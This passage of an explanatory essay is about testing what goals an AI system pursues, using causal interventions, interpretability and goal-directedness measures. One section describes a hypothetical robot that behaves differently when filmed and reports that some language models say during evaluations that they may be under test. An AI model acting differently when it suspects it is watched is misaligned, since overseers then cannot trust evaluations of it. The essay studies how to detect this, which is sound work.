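A trained policy is usually fixed, so it can't adapt when a mechanism changes. Kenton and colleagues accept that, by their definition, most trained policies are not agents, although the training process is. They say the same of a thermostat, whose designers would have built it differently if it had to control a cooler.

This is a problem for an observer who wants to know what the finished robot is pursuing. If the developer moved the mats and retrained the robot with rewards at the door, the new robot would probably learn to find doors. That would show that the training process responds to where the rewards are, but the original robot might still have been seeking mats, because retraining can replace the goal the observer was trying to measure.

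Many useful tests don't require retraining. A fixed policy can still respond to what it observes, so an experimenter can move a visible mat or coin and watch how the agent responds. It is harder to test whether an agent values keys only for opening chests, because an agent with a fixed policy may have no way to learn that the chests now open without keys. With a language model, the experimenter can often describe the change in the prompt, as Ward and colleagues did with the ambulance.

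But a prompt can change more than the experimenter intends. In another of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A prompt that named the explosive without mentioning the user's knowledge would show whether the name alone caused the refusal.

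### Tests that a system can recognise

Moving the mat is a clean intervention only if nothing else that affects the robot's choice changes with it. Suppose a robot delivers to doors when a camera crew is present and to mats otherwise. If a crew films every test, the robot will pass them all. Let M be the position of the mat, C the presence of the crew and A the place where the robot leaves the parcel. The observer wants to know

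P(A | do(M = gate), C = absent),

but the tests only measure

P(A | do(M = gate), C = present).

The two are equal if the crew makes no difference to the robot, but these tests can't show that it makes none. This matters in practice because some language models produce text during evaluations stating that they may be being tested.

A system's suspicion that it is being tested makes the test misleading only when the suspicion affects its behaviour and is more common in tests than in ordinary use. The observer then lacks data on how the system behaves when the mat has moved and it doesn't suspect a test. Ordinary deliveries to houses with stray mats and no crew present could supply some. The observer could also add or remove suspected signs of a test while keeping the mat in the same place away from the door. Neither method is certain to work, because the system may respond to signs that the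 observer hasn't noticed.

### Interventions inside the system

Observers can also intervene on a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. For example, they could overwrite the activations that seem to encode the mat's position and check whether the robot changes course. This doesn't require an unusual scene that might reveal the test, but they have to know what the activations represent.

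Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about a model's internals need the same care as other causal claims. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusals, that is only an association. If changing the activations makes refusals more frequent, the experimenter has found a way to influence refusals on the tested prompts. This doesn't show that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, because another part of the network might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the method will work on new kinds of prompt. Whether the change would have caused a refusal in a particular past case is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires further assumptions.

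Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the internal workings of models and found that roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong.

The features inside a network also have to be identifiable. Suppose one method describes a robot's activations with two numbers, the door's position x and the mat's position y, and another uses x + y and x − y. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so both reconstruct the activations equally well, but only the first contains a separate "mat" feature. Many methods are designed to find descriptions in which few features are active at once, but Joshi and colleagues point out that this criterion alone doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

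Joshi and colleagues describe a method that provably recovers the concepts that vary in its data, up to their order and scale. But the method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The robot's training images would cause the same problem, because the door and the mat always move together. Someone who inspects the robot's internals to avoid experimenting with the mat might therefore still need images in which the mat has moved without the door.

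A related approach, *causal abstraction*, tests whether a network implements a particular simpler algorithm. It looks for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. On the training route, an observer could then match the same robot to an algorithm that finds doors and to one that finds mats. Most researchers use only linear maps, which makes a match more informative but assumes that the network encodes its features linearly. The paper argues that without the restriction to linear maps, there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

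Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and colleagues the objection that researchers should judge these methods by whether they succeed at useful tasks. An observer can find that a particular edit stops the robot heading for mats without having a unique description of its network. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success may not carry over to new conditions, and that stating the assumptions shows what to check first. An observer can act on both views by choosing a linear map using some houses, predicting what an edit will do in others, and rejecting the map if the predictions fail.

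### Systems without a single stable goal

Some systems may have no single goal. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents in a reinforcement learning system with an actor and a critic. The actor tries to choose whatever the critic rates highest, while the critic tries to make accurate predictions. If the modeller leaves out the internal variables, the same system appears as one agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. The procedure can also wrongly merge separate agents. When a person and a robot share a utility, it attributes all their decisions to one agent.

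A system may also appear to have an extra goal because it is gathering information. Levine describes a theory from neuroscience in which agents value informative observations as well as the outcomes they want. Such a robot might visit a mat at the gate because it had never seen one there. Repeating the test until the robot is used to seeing a mat there would help distinguish curiosity from a lasting interest in mats.

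Goals can also change with the situation. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of day, and a mouse always goes to the cheese on one kind and always avoids it on the other. Overall, it goes to the cheese half the time, so its MEG score for cheese is 0. If the utility function can also depend on the kind of day, the score rises to 0.69, the maximum for this choice. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about systems that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness is fully visible only if the utility function can depend on the instruction.

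A learned objective can therefore be a rule that assigns different goals to different situations. This answers the objection as long as the rule is simple enough to test in new situations. A rule with a separate goal for every recorded day would fit all of the mouse's past behavior but could not predict what the mouse will do next.
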